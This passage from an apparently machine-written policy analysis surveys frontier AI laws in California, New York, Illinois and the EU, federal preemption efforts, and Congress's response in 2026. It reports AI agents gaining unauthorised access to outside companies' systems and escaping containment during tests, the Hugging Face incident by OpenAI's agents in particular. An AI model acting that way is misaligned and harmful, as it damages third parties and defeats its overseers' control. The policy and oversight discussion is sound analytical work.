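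The small number of state laws on frontier AI may understate legislators' concern about it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court but exempted several subjects, including child safety and data centres. Brennen thinks this may have steered states towards the exempt subjects. Legislators who cared equally about chatbots and frontier models would have had a good reason to start with chatbots.

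Politicians can also connect issues that voters keep apart. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a federal moratorium on new AI data centres several months before he proposed a ban on superintelligence. A voter who first hears from Sanders about electricity bills may later hear from him about the risk of human extinction. The data centre industry seems to take its opponents seriously, since Public Citizen found that the number of lobbyists working on data centres had grown by nearly 500 per cent in three years.

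A construction moratorium would affect frontier AI even if its supporters never thought about safety, because companies need more computing power to train larger models. But it would slow careful and careless developers alike, and each would still decide when a finished model was safe enough to release.

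## Where decisions about frontier AI are now being made

Laws in three US states and the European Union directly address how companies judge the safety of their models, unlike the local votes against data centres. People have also begun suing AI companies, while the federal government still relies mainly on voluntary commitments. In punctuated-equilibrium terms, the issue has moved into new venues. Whether self-governance is ending depends on how much decision-making power the companies have lost to those venues.

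### Three states with nearly the same law

On 29 September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a way to shut their models down.

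The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million the year before. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The harm counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades its developer's or user's control.

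New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after she and legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The replacement, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows California's law closely and omits the ban on deployment. It also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer's first violation can cost it at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later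 one $3 million instead of $30 million.

Illinois then added audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration and whistleblower rules, 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
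| Large developers must publish and follow a framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A developer that passes the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million still has to report incidents and publish basic facts about its models. It does not need a framework, and the main fines in all three laws apply only to large developers. A start-up with billions from investors and few customers could therefore train a frontier model without having to write a safety policy. New entrants weakened self-regulation in other industries, and these laws leave a similar gap.

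Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created "a de facto national compliance standard", because developers release the same models everywhere. This seems right about the requirement to publish a framework, since a framework posted on a website can be read in all fifty states.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states. Two large states, New York and Illinois, adopted much of its text within about nine months. This looks like the start of a cascade, though a small one, with only three of fifty states involved. New York weakened its bill to match California's, while Illinois added to California's text.

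### Which promises became duties

The legislators openly built on what companies were already doing. SB 53 includes a finding, repeated almost word for word in New York's law, that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that some developers' reporting was not consistent enough or sufficient to protect the public.

| Voluntary practice | What the state laws require | What the company still decides |
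|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | What it says |
| Set thresholds for severe risk | Describe how it defines and tests them | Where they lie |
| Assess models and report on them | Publish summaries of the risk assessments by the day of release | Which tests to run |
| Let outsiders test models | Describe how it uses outside assessors; in Illinois, also hire an auditor | In California and New York, whether to use any |
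| Protect unreleased model weights | Describe its security practices and follow them | How strong they are |
| Share information about risks with governments | Report critical incidents and regularly summarise risks from internal use | What its internal assessments cover |
| Explain changes to the framework | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Whether to loosen it |
| Stop if safeguards are inadequate | Nothing, unless its own framework says so | Whether to promise it |

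Four of the eight White House commitments have no counterpart in these state laws: rewards for people who find flaws, marks on AI-generated content, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as cancer. The laws follow the Seoul commitments more closely, using the same format of thresholds, assessments and safeguards. But they omit the clearest Seoul promise, that a company will not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the model's risks below its thresholds.

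Some of the new duties would have settled earlier disputes. The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned a promise made in Seoul that set no deadline for publication. California now requires a large developer to publish its risk summaries by the time it releases a frontier model, and a company that published them weeks late could be fined.

California's attorney general can now sue a company that violates its legal duty to follow its published framework. Before 2026, a company that released a model its own framework ruled out would have broken only a voluntary commitment.

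But the company could change the framework first. California gives it 30 days to publish the change and its reasons, and no official has to approve either. On a plain reading, a company could loosen a rule, release a model under the new rule the next day and explain the change up to four weeks later. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about whether a company is complying with its framework, so the company would have to be careful what it said in the meantime.

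Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy shows how little the law limits such changes. On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, the company dropped its unilateral promise to stop. The statute required Anthropic to publish the new text and justify the change, which it did, but did not require it to keep the promise.

The laws may encourage vaguer frameworks. A company can be fined for crossing a precise threshold it promised to stop at, but it would be hard to prosecute if it had only promised to "consider appropriate measures." Anthropic gave a different reason for revising its framework, and one revision is too little evidence to blame the law. Still, lawyers who review frameworks before publication will presumably notice the incentive.

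The fines are small compared with developers' revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer that only just counts as large, and 0.005 per cent for one with revenue of $20 billion. Prosecutors can seek a fine for each violation, and a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might cost it more than the fine, through lost customers or a negligence case. The fine alone would not deter a company that expected to earn a billion dollars from an early release.

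### Auditors and the rules they check

Illinois's law deals with a weakness in the other two, which rely on companies to report on themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move "from transparency to verification".

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must get access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require it to read them on site and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary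 and a redacted copy.

State officials can ask for the report too, but the law lets the company remove trade secrets and some other sensitive material first. Officials may therefore have trouble telling whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing test result.

Under the Illinois law, the auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, so the law does not solve the scope problem that Tom Wheeler saw in the White House accord. It does, however, let Illinois fine a company that refuses an audit. The accord's signatories agreed to hire auditors a year before Illinois will require them, so readers in 2027 will be able to see the results of voluntary audits before compulsory ones begin.

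Companies also influenced the Illinois law. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, legislators amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, a group called Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. The changes clarified auditors' qualifications and protected confidential information. Legislators also moved the law's start date from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under it.

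California took a less demanding route to outside checks in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813. The law formalizes a voluntary practice without requiring developers to take part. According to LaCasse, the state must designate "independent verification organizations" to assess new frontier models. The office of Senator McNerney, whose bill it was, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". The verifiers would judge whether a model goes beyond minimum legal requirements, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers.

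New York's law leaves the most room for new requirements. It requires large developers to fund a new office within the Department of Financial Services. That office can add reporting and publication requirements through regulation, without another vote by the legislature. It may also outlast the public attention that led to its creation.

### Europe's voluntary code and binding law

The European Union combines voluntary commitments with law. Its AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act describes these duties only in general terms, so the European Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet them.

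Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that offer their models in Europe must obey the Act. Signing gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, and companies that don't sign have to find another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Like the American frameworks, the code lets companies write much of their own policy, including when a risk becomes unacceptable. But the Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

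Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained these enforcement powers over general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is a short time to investigate and fine a large company, so the absence of a well-known case by December would be weak evidence of whether the Commission intends to use its powers. Europe has still gone further than any American state in one respect, because its officials can challenge a company's judgement that its model is safe enough.

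### Britain's compact before its bill

Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, and it still puts international agreement ahead of domestic law. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

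A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September. According to Business Quarter, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. There is some logic to waiting, since most frontier developers are American and a British law alone might have little influence on how they train models. But G20 governments compete over AI, so a bill that waits for them to agree on the compact could be delayed for a long time. If the compact sets out principles with no enforcer, Britain will have made another voluntary commitment.

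### Courts as an unplanned venue

Courts can act without new legislation, because someone who believes an AI company has broken an existing law can sue. On 29 September 2026, the day companies signed the White House accord, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The suit concerns a July incident in which OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without permission. The group says this violated California's computer-access law. It is seeking an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but no damages. OpenAI acknowledges that the incident was serious but calls the suit "completely without merit".

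Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, so a private group has to use an older statute. SB 53 might not have helped much anyway, because unauthorised access to another company's computers is not in itself a critical safety incident under that law. Most of the definitions require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It does not apply to tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether the July incident qualifies.

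Florida's attorney general has also asked for OpenAI to be restrained. A state official has more resources than a small advocacy group and does not have to show that the company harmed him personally, a requirement that can be a serious obstacle for private plaintiffs.

An injunction would be the first binding limit in this record that a company neither wrote nor agreed to. But it would apply to only one company and one kind of conduct, and a judge deciding a computer-access case would have no reason to set thresholds for biological weapons. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told Tech Policy Press that existing laws may apply to the incident but predicted "a lot of confusing case law". He would prefer a clear statute, with strict liability when AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. A company would then have to pay for the harm even if it had been careful, so following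 its own framework would not be a defense.

### The attempt to close the state venues

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, and Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject. Both are forms of preemption. For companies that dislike state rules, preemption is the opposite of venue shopping because it removes venues their critics could use.

| When | What supporters tried | What happened |
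|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | A ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a budget bill | The House passed it, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | A new attempt by House Republicans to block enforcement of state AI laws | Congress did not pass it |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to sue states and restricted some federal broadband funds | In force |
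| 20 March 2026 | A White House request for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress did not pass one |
| 4 June 2026 | A draft House bill to freeze state AI laws for three years | Its sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July |
| 1 July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission proposal to treat some state AI laws as overridden by federal rules | The commission asked for public comments |
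| 23 July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would limit state rules on frontier developers | In committee, with changes planned |

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes the November attempt. When Congress did not act, the administration issued an order on 11 December telling the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The task force can sue, but it has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress has passed no frontier AI law that SB 53 could conflict with.

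The order did not stop New York from regulating frontier AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the order's aim of avoiding "50 discordant" state standards. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), a week after the White House asked Congress for a national standard. By June, states were increasingly passing the laws Trump had warned them against, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Brennen's count suggests the order may have had more effect in other states.

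Colorado is the clearest case of a state that retreated. In 2024 it passed a broad law on AI used for important decisions, such as hiring. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both challenged the law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with one that mainly requires notices. The suits may not be the only reason, since businesses and the governor had wanted changes for some time. Still, a threat to sue can change a state's law even if the suit would have failed.

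The proposals in Congress have become narrower. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the June draft, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, as 269 pages long. States would stop legislating for three years, and in exchange the leading companies would have to open up their models. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

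Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Its effect on those laws would depend largely on whether a court read "new" to include laws that states had already passed.

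On 19 November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state protections but allow stronger ones. Suppose Congress required annual audits and New York later required a company to delay any model that failed one. A federal ceiling would cancel New York's rule, while a floor would leave it in place. Broadband Breakfast reports that the House will be more receptive to Trahan's approach in January, when Democrats take control. Trump would still have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto.

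All three state laws let a company meet some of their requirements by following an equivalent federal rule, if state officials have approved that rule as a substitute. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

To settle the dispute, OpenAI has proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the common parts of the three state laws into federal law and then stop states from regulating the same risks. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that Congress can override state laws in a day, but the federal evaluations OpenAI proposes depend on tests nobody has yet developed, including tests for loss of control. If Congress did that first, companies could spend years with no working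 state or federal rules. Khan also notes that under OpenAI's plan the federal evaluator could not block a release, and the company could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Anthropic's rival proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests.

A federal ceiling would also affect the pace of later changes. At present, state legislatures such as New York's or Illinois's can respond to an incident even if Congress is deadlocked, which relieves some of the pressure for rules. A ceiling would leave Congress as the only legislature able to tighten the rules, and friction is much greater there. If punctuated-equilibrium theory is right, companies that won a ceiling would get a few quieter years, followed by a higher risk of one very large change.

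### Replacement in layers, or self-governance inside the law

These decisions support two readings. One is that law is already replacing self-governance layer by layer. California required companies to publish frameworks, New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents and created an office, and Illinois added audits. Europe attached large fines to similar duties. Each step was modest, but nearly all made the rules more binding, and none required a vote in Congress. Mahoney and Thelen's account of gradual change would predict this pattern. The laws also meet much of the opening section's definition of codification, since they cover much of what companies had promised and have an enforcer and penalties.

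The second reading is based on what companies still decide. They choose their thresholds, their tests and whether to promise to stop, and the American laws mostly require them to publish those choices and follow them until they revise them. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a stronger version of this arrangement, which they called "enforced self-regulation". Each company would write its own rules, but a regulator would have to approve them and could send weak ones back. The three states' laws make companies' rules enforceable but don't require a regulator to approve them. A company can therefore comply with low standards, provided its framework covers the required topics and it follows that framework.

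The second reading better describes the American laws as they stand. Its supporters can note that legislators removed the shutdown requirement in California's vetoed bill and New York's ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk. The first reading may still prove right about where the laws are heading. The 1938 drug law became stricter in 1962, partly because of earlier work by the officials who ran it. New York's office could have a similar effect if it uses its power to make rules.

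Several events over the next two years would help to decide between them. One of the most informative would be a penalty for breaking a framework. A fine for releasing a model in breach of the company's own threshold would show that the state can hold a company to a judgement it would rather revise, whereas a fine for publishing a report late would show only that reporting is compulsory. It would be even stronger evidence if an official rejected a framework because its thresholds were too lenient. The European Commission already has the power to try this. The American statutes give state officials no clear right to do so, and an attempt would probably end in court.

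The next important loosening of a company's safety framework will be another test of whether California's duty to explain changes has much effect. If a company drops a demanding promise and the state's attorney general accepts a short justification, the duty is mostly a formality. If the justification leads to an investigation or a new bill, publishing it has had consequences beyond what the law's text requires. From January 2027, California must also publish a yearly anonymised summary of critical incidents. An empty summary could mean that nothing serious happened or that the definition of a critical incident is too narrow to include what did.

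Illinois's first audit reports, due from 2028, should be easier to interpret. If an auditor finds a serious departure from a company's framework and the company then delays a release or makes a costly repair, that would be evidence of real outside control. A run of clean reports from companies that had made their frameworks easier to satisfy in 2027 would be evidence against it. Readers will need the earlier versions of the frameworks to check for such changes.

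## The 2026 agent incidents as a test of a triggering event

California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier AI laws without waiting for a disaster. Congress may need one, because a federal law has to overcome much more friction. In *After Disaster* (1997), a study of how disasters affect Congress, the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn about the event at almost the same time. The last condition matters because insiders then have no time to agree on a reassuring explanation before their critics find out.

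Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using news coverage and congressional testimony. Earthquakes helped an organised group of scientists and engineers who already wanted stricter building standards and more research. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, so Congress mostly discussed relief for the places they had hit. The public could not see the harm from Three Mile Island, and the industry and its critics disagreed about whether the accident showed that reactors were dangerous or that their safety systems worked.

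Disasters often change the agenda without changing the law, because a committee chair can call a hearing alone, but passing a law takes a solution that a majority of legislators will accept. The *Exxon Valdez* spill is a good example of an event that did lead to a law. Congress had argued about oil spill liability since the 1970s, largely because the House and Senate disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. The spill made further delay embarrassing, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 let states keep their stricter rules.

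Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody knows beforehand which ones will have an effect. The label also avoids a circular argument, since the theory could never fail if only events that changed policy counted as focusing events.

### Whether the July incident qualifies

In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without authorisation. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office.

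The Hugging Face incident meets most of Birkland's definition. It was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that worse could happen. It harmed an identifiable victim, but that victim was a technology company that most voters had probably never heard of.

The incident fits the condition about simultaneous discovery less well. People on the Alaskan coast could see the oil, but an AI company may be the only one that knows what its models have done. Hugging Face published its account first, and OpenAI followed five days later. Anthropic found its own cases only when it searched for them. At the September Senate hearing, which Liu covered, Senator Andy Kim worried that many such incidents may never become public.

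This gives AI companies some control over whether a focusing event happens. A few months without reported incidents could mean that models are behaving well or that nobody has checked. The reporting rules in state law help only if an incident meets their narrow definitions.

### Bills in July and August

The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026). The same day, six House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released in draft on 4 June.

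The incident therefore cannot have caused the bill, although it may have influenced the final text. The June draft gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident. The July bill cut this to 72 hours and added a power for the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company was using it only internally. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90. The sponsors had been revising the draft for seven weeks, so it is unclear how many of the changes came after they heard about the Hugging Face incident.

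The bill's duties depend on a developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments among them. Unlike the state laws, the bill considers what a company spends on AI as well as what it earns, which partly closes the loophole for rich start-ups with few customers. It would require companies to report incidents but would not give the officials who receive the reports the power to demand documents.

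By 6 August, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require frontier companies to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their models in an emergency. Moran had separately introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would give companies seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones.

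California's vetoed SB 1047 included a requirement that companies be able to shut down their models. A House Republican was now sponsoring a similar one, which suggests that the incident, or the months before it, had made the idea more respectable.

### The Senate in September

Most of the Senate's response came about seven weeks after the incident. On 10 September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, announced an investigation of OpenAI. He asked for internal communications and technical information by 1 October (Kapko 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He also complained that the outside auditors who examined the incident had only "limited visibility" into it.

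Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI the same day to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) includes the company's reply that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. That week, Bernie Sanders also announced that he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules.

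Less drastic legislation briefly seemed close. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported a split over how far to go, although the talks remained the most likely route to a law that year.

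The negotiators wanted to place a "duty of care" on AI developers, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under one proposal, the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

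A duty of care would go further than the three state laws because a company could breach it even while following its own framework. A power to block models would also go further, because none of those laws lets the government overrule a company's decision to release a model.

Meanwhile, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on a different AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By then, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

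The talks between Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, then stopped. Early on 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that both senators said they were at a standstill. Cruz said that "we don’t yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that the committee could not vote on one until the lame duck, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

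That same day, the companies signed their accord at the White House, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill for an AI Safety Board in the Senate. Cruz's objection was enough to block it. Warner promised to keep pushing (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate did pass two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency.

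### The hearing and the election

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September. Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and asked for independent tests throughout a model's development. Hawley was more interested in making companies pay for the damage their systems cause.

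Of these proposals, liability would still let a company choose its own safeguards, whereas independent tests during development would involve outsiders before any harm occurred.

In early October, a House Democrat also released a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Later that month, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that Washington was losing patience with AI company leaders, whose public warnings had made them a political liability.

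In November Democrats won majorities in both chambers. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, which voters often treat as separate issues, so some respondents may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

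AI also became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published a letter dated 19 November that asked the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". The letter suggested a select committee on AI and a possible ban on systems that improve themselves without human control. Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations and liability for developers (Giella, 2026).

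In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2 December 2026), VandeHei and Allen summed up the result of the autumn's appeals as "no new laws, no real enforcement". They also reported that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks. This is some evidence that a company can slow down without a law requiring it, but Anthropic chose both the delay and its length.

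| Bill or draft | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Set broad federal AI rules and freeze state laws for three years | Released as a draft in June; its frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and incident reports, allow emergency suspensions and limit state rules | In a House committee, with changes planned |
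| AI Kill Switch Act | Require companies to be able to shut down their models | Introduced in the House, not passed into law |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Require reports to the Commerce Department within seven days | Introduced, not passed into law |
| Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Create a duty of care, possibly with a power to block models | At a standstill when last reported, on 29 September |
| Warner's bill | Create an AI Safety Board | Blocked in the Senate by Cruz's objection |
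| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development | Introduced in September, not passed into law |

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but they will have to start over in a Congress with different leaders. Casar has already narrowed his goal. He told *Reason* in November that a ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

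### Why attention rose when it did

If the incident alone had caused the Senate's alarm, most of the response should have come in July. Congress is usually away in August, which explains some of the delay. But before Hawley opened his investigation, OpenAI and outside auditors also published reports on the incident in late August, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September. Hawley's letter cited new evidence about the incident and the latest warnings from AI researchers.

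One researcher's resignation would normally be much less serious than an intrusion into another company's systems, but this one came when senators already had an example of what Coxon was warning about. This resembles the earlier threshold example, in which a small shock has a large effect because pressure from a previous one has lasted. The reports probably helped that pressure last by giving senators something to quote after the news coverage faded.

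The resignation might have had much the same effect even without the incident. Coxon's warning spread widely online, and the heads of several companies called for a slowdown soon afterwards. The effects of the incident and the warnings cannot be separated after the fact, so it is best to attribute the autumn's attention to both.

### Why no law followed

The simplest explanation is that nobody died. Legislators had no grieving families to invite to a hearing, and the victim was a company that could look after itself. This fits Birkland's account of Three Mile Island, where the harm was hard to see. But Congress passed the 1962 drug law even though most of the children harmed by thalidomide were in Europe. Congress had photographs of those children and a bill that was already advancing. Visible victims seem to matter more than domestic ones, and the July incident had neither.

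The race with China explains some of the opposition. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), Garekar reports that Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he sees AI as a contest with China. At the September hearing, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if America did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, had a similar worry. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that the Chinese government, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. Warner had already argued that America could make AI safer without losing the race, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026).

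The race with Chinese developers explains the failure of the proposed pause better than the failure of the modest bills. If the race were the main obstacle, Congress should have found it easier to pass bills that barely slow companies down. Yet the bill requiring companies to report incidents to the Commerce Department within a week did not pass either, though it would hardly have threatened their lead. The race could still have hurt the modest bills indirectly if legislators expected Trump to veto any AI law and saw little point in trying.

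### How much the Senate's rules explain

Senate procedure clearly stopped Warner's bill to create a federal safety board. The Senate can pass a bill quickly if nobody objects, so a single senator can block this route. It works well for uncontroversial measures, such as Warner's customer service bill, but a new safety board was never likely to pass this way.

A blocked bill can still go through a committee and then to the floor, where opponents can delay it unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. The FRONTIER Act was still in a House committee, where Senate rules do not apply. Procedure therefore explains how one senator stopped a bill that afternoon, but not why the other bills stalled.

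Hickenlooper estimates that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats in January. With 56, they would still need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that Senate rules require to end debate on a bill. Given Trump's opposition, they would also need to override a veto, which takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. If every senator voted, that would mean 67 votes in the Senate, including eleven Republicans.

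### Whether the accord relieved the pressure

The accord could have relieved enough pressure to make a law seem unnecessary, since small concessions can delay a larger change. But the order of events on 29 September counts against this as the main explanation. Everett and Gold published their report before dawn, and the companies signed the accord later that day, so the talks had stalled before the accord was public. Senators may have heard that an agreement was coming, because the Speaker of the House had discussed the idea with Mark Zuckerberg, but there is no evidence that this is why they stopped.

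The pressure also continued after the signing. Hawley's hearing took place the next day, Democrats published new plans within about a week, and AI company leaders asked for limits again at the end of November. If the accord had satisfied Congress, the pressure should have eased.

The accord may have had a smaller effect on people who were already reluctant. A Republican who didn't want to vote for new regulation in the lame-duck session could point out that the companies had just agreed to hire auditors. It would be evidence of this effect if a senator had supported a federal law in early September and then cited the accord as a reason to wait. The public record as of early December does not seem to contain a clear case.

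### How long earlier laws took

The case for "too little time" depends on how quickly Congress usually acts after a disaster. The table lists some of the cases described earlier, along with the laws that followed the 2001 terrorist attacks and the 2008 financial crisis.

| Event | Federal law | Delay |
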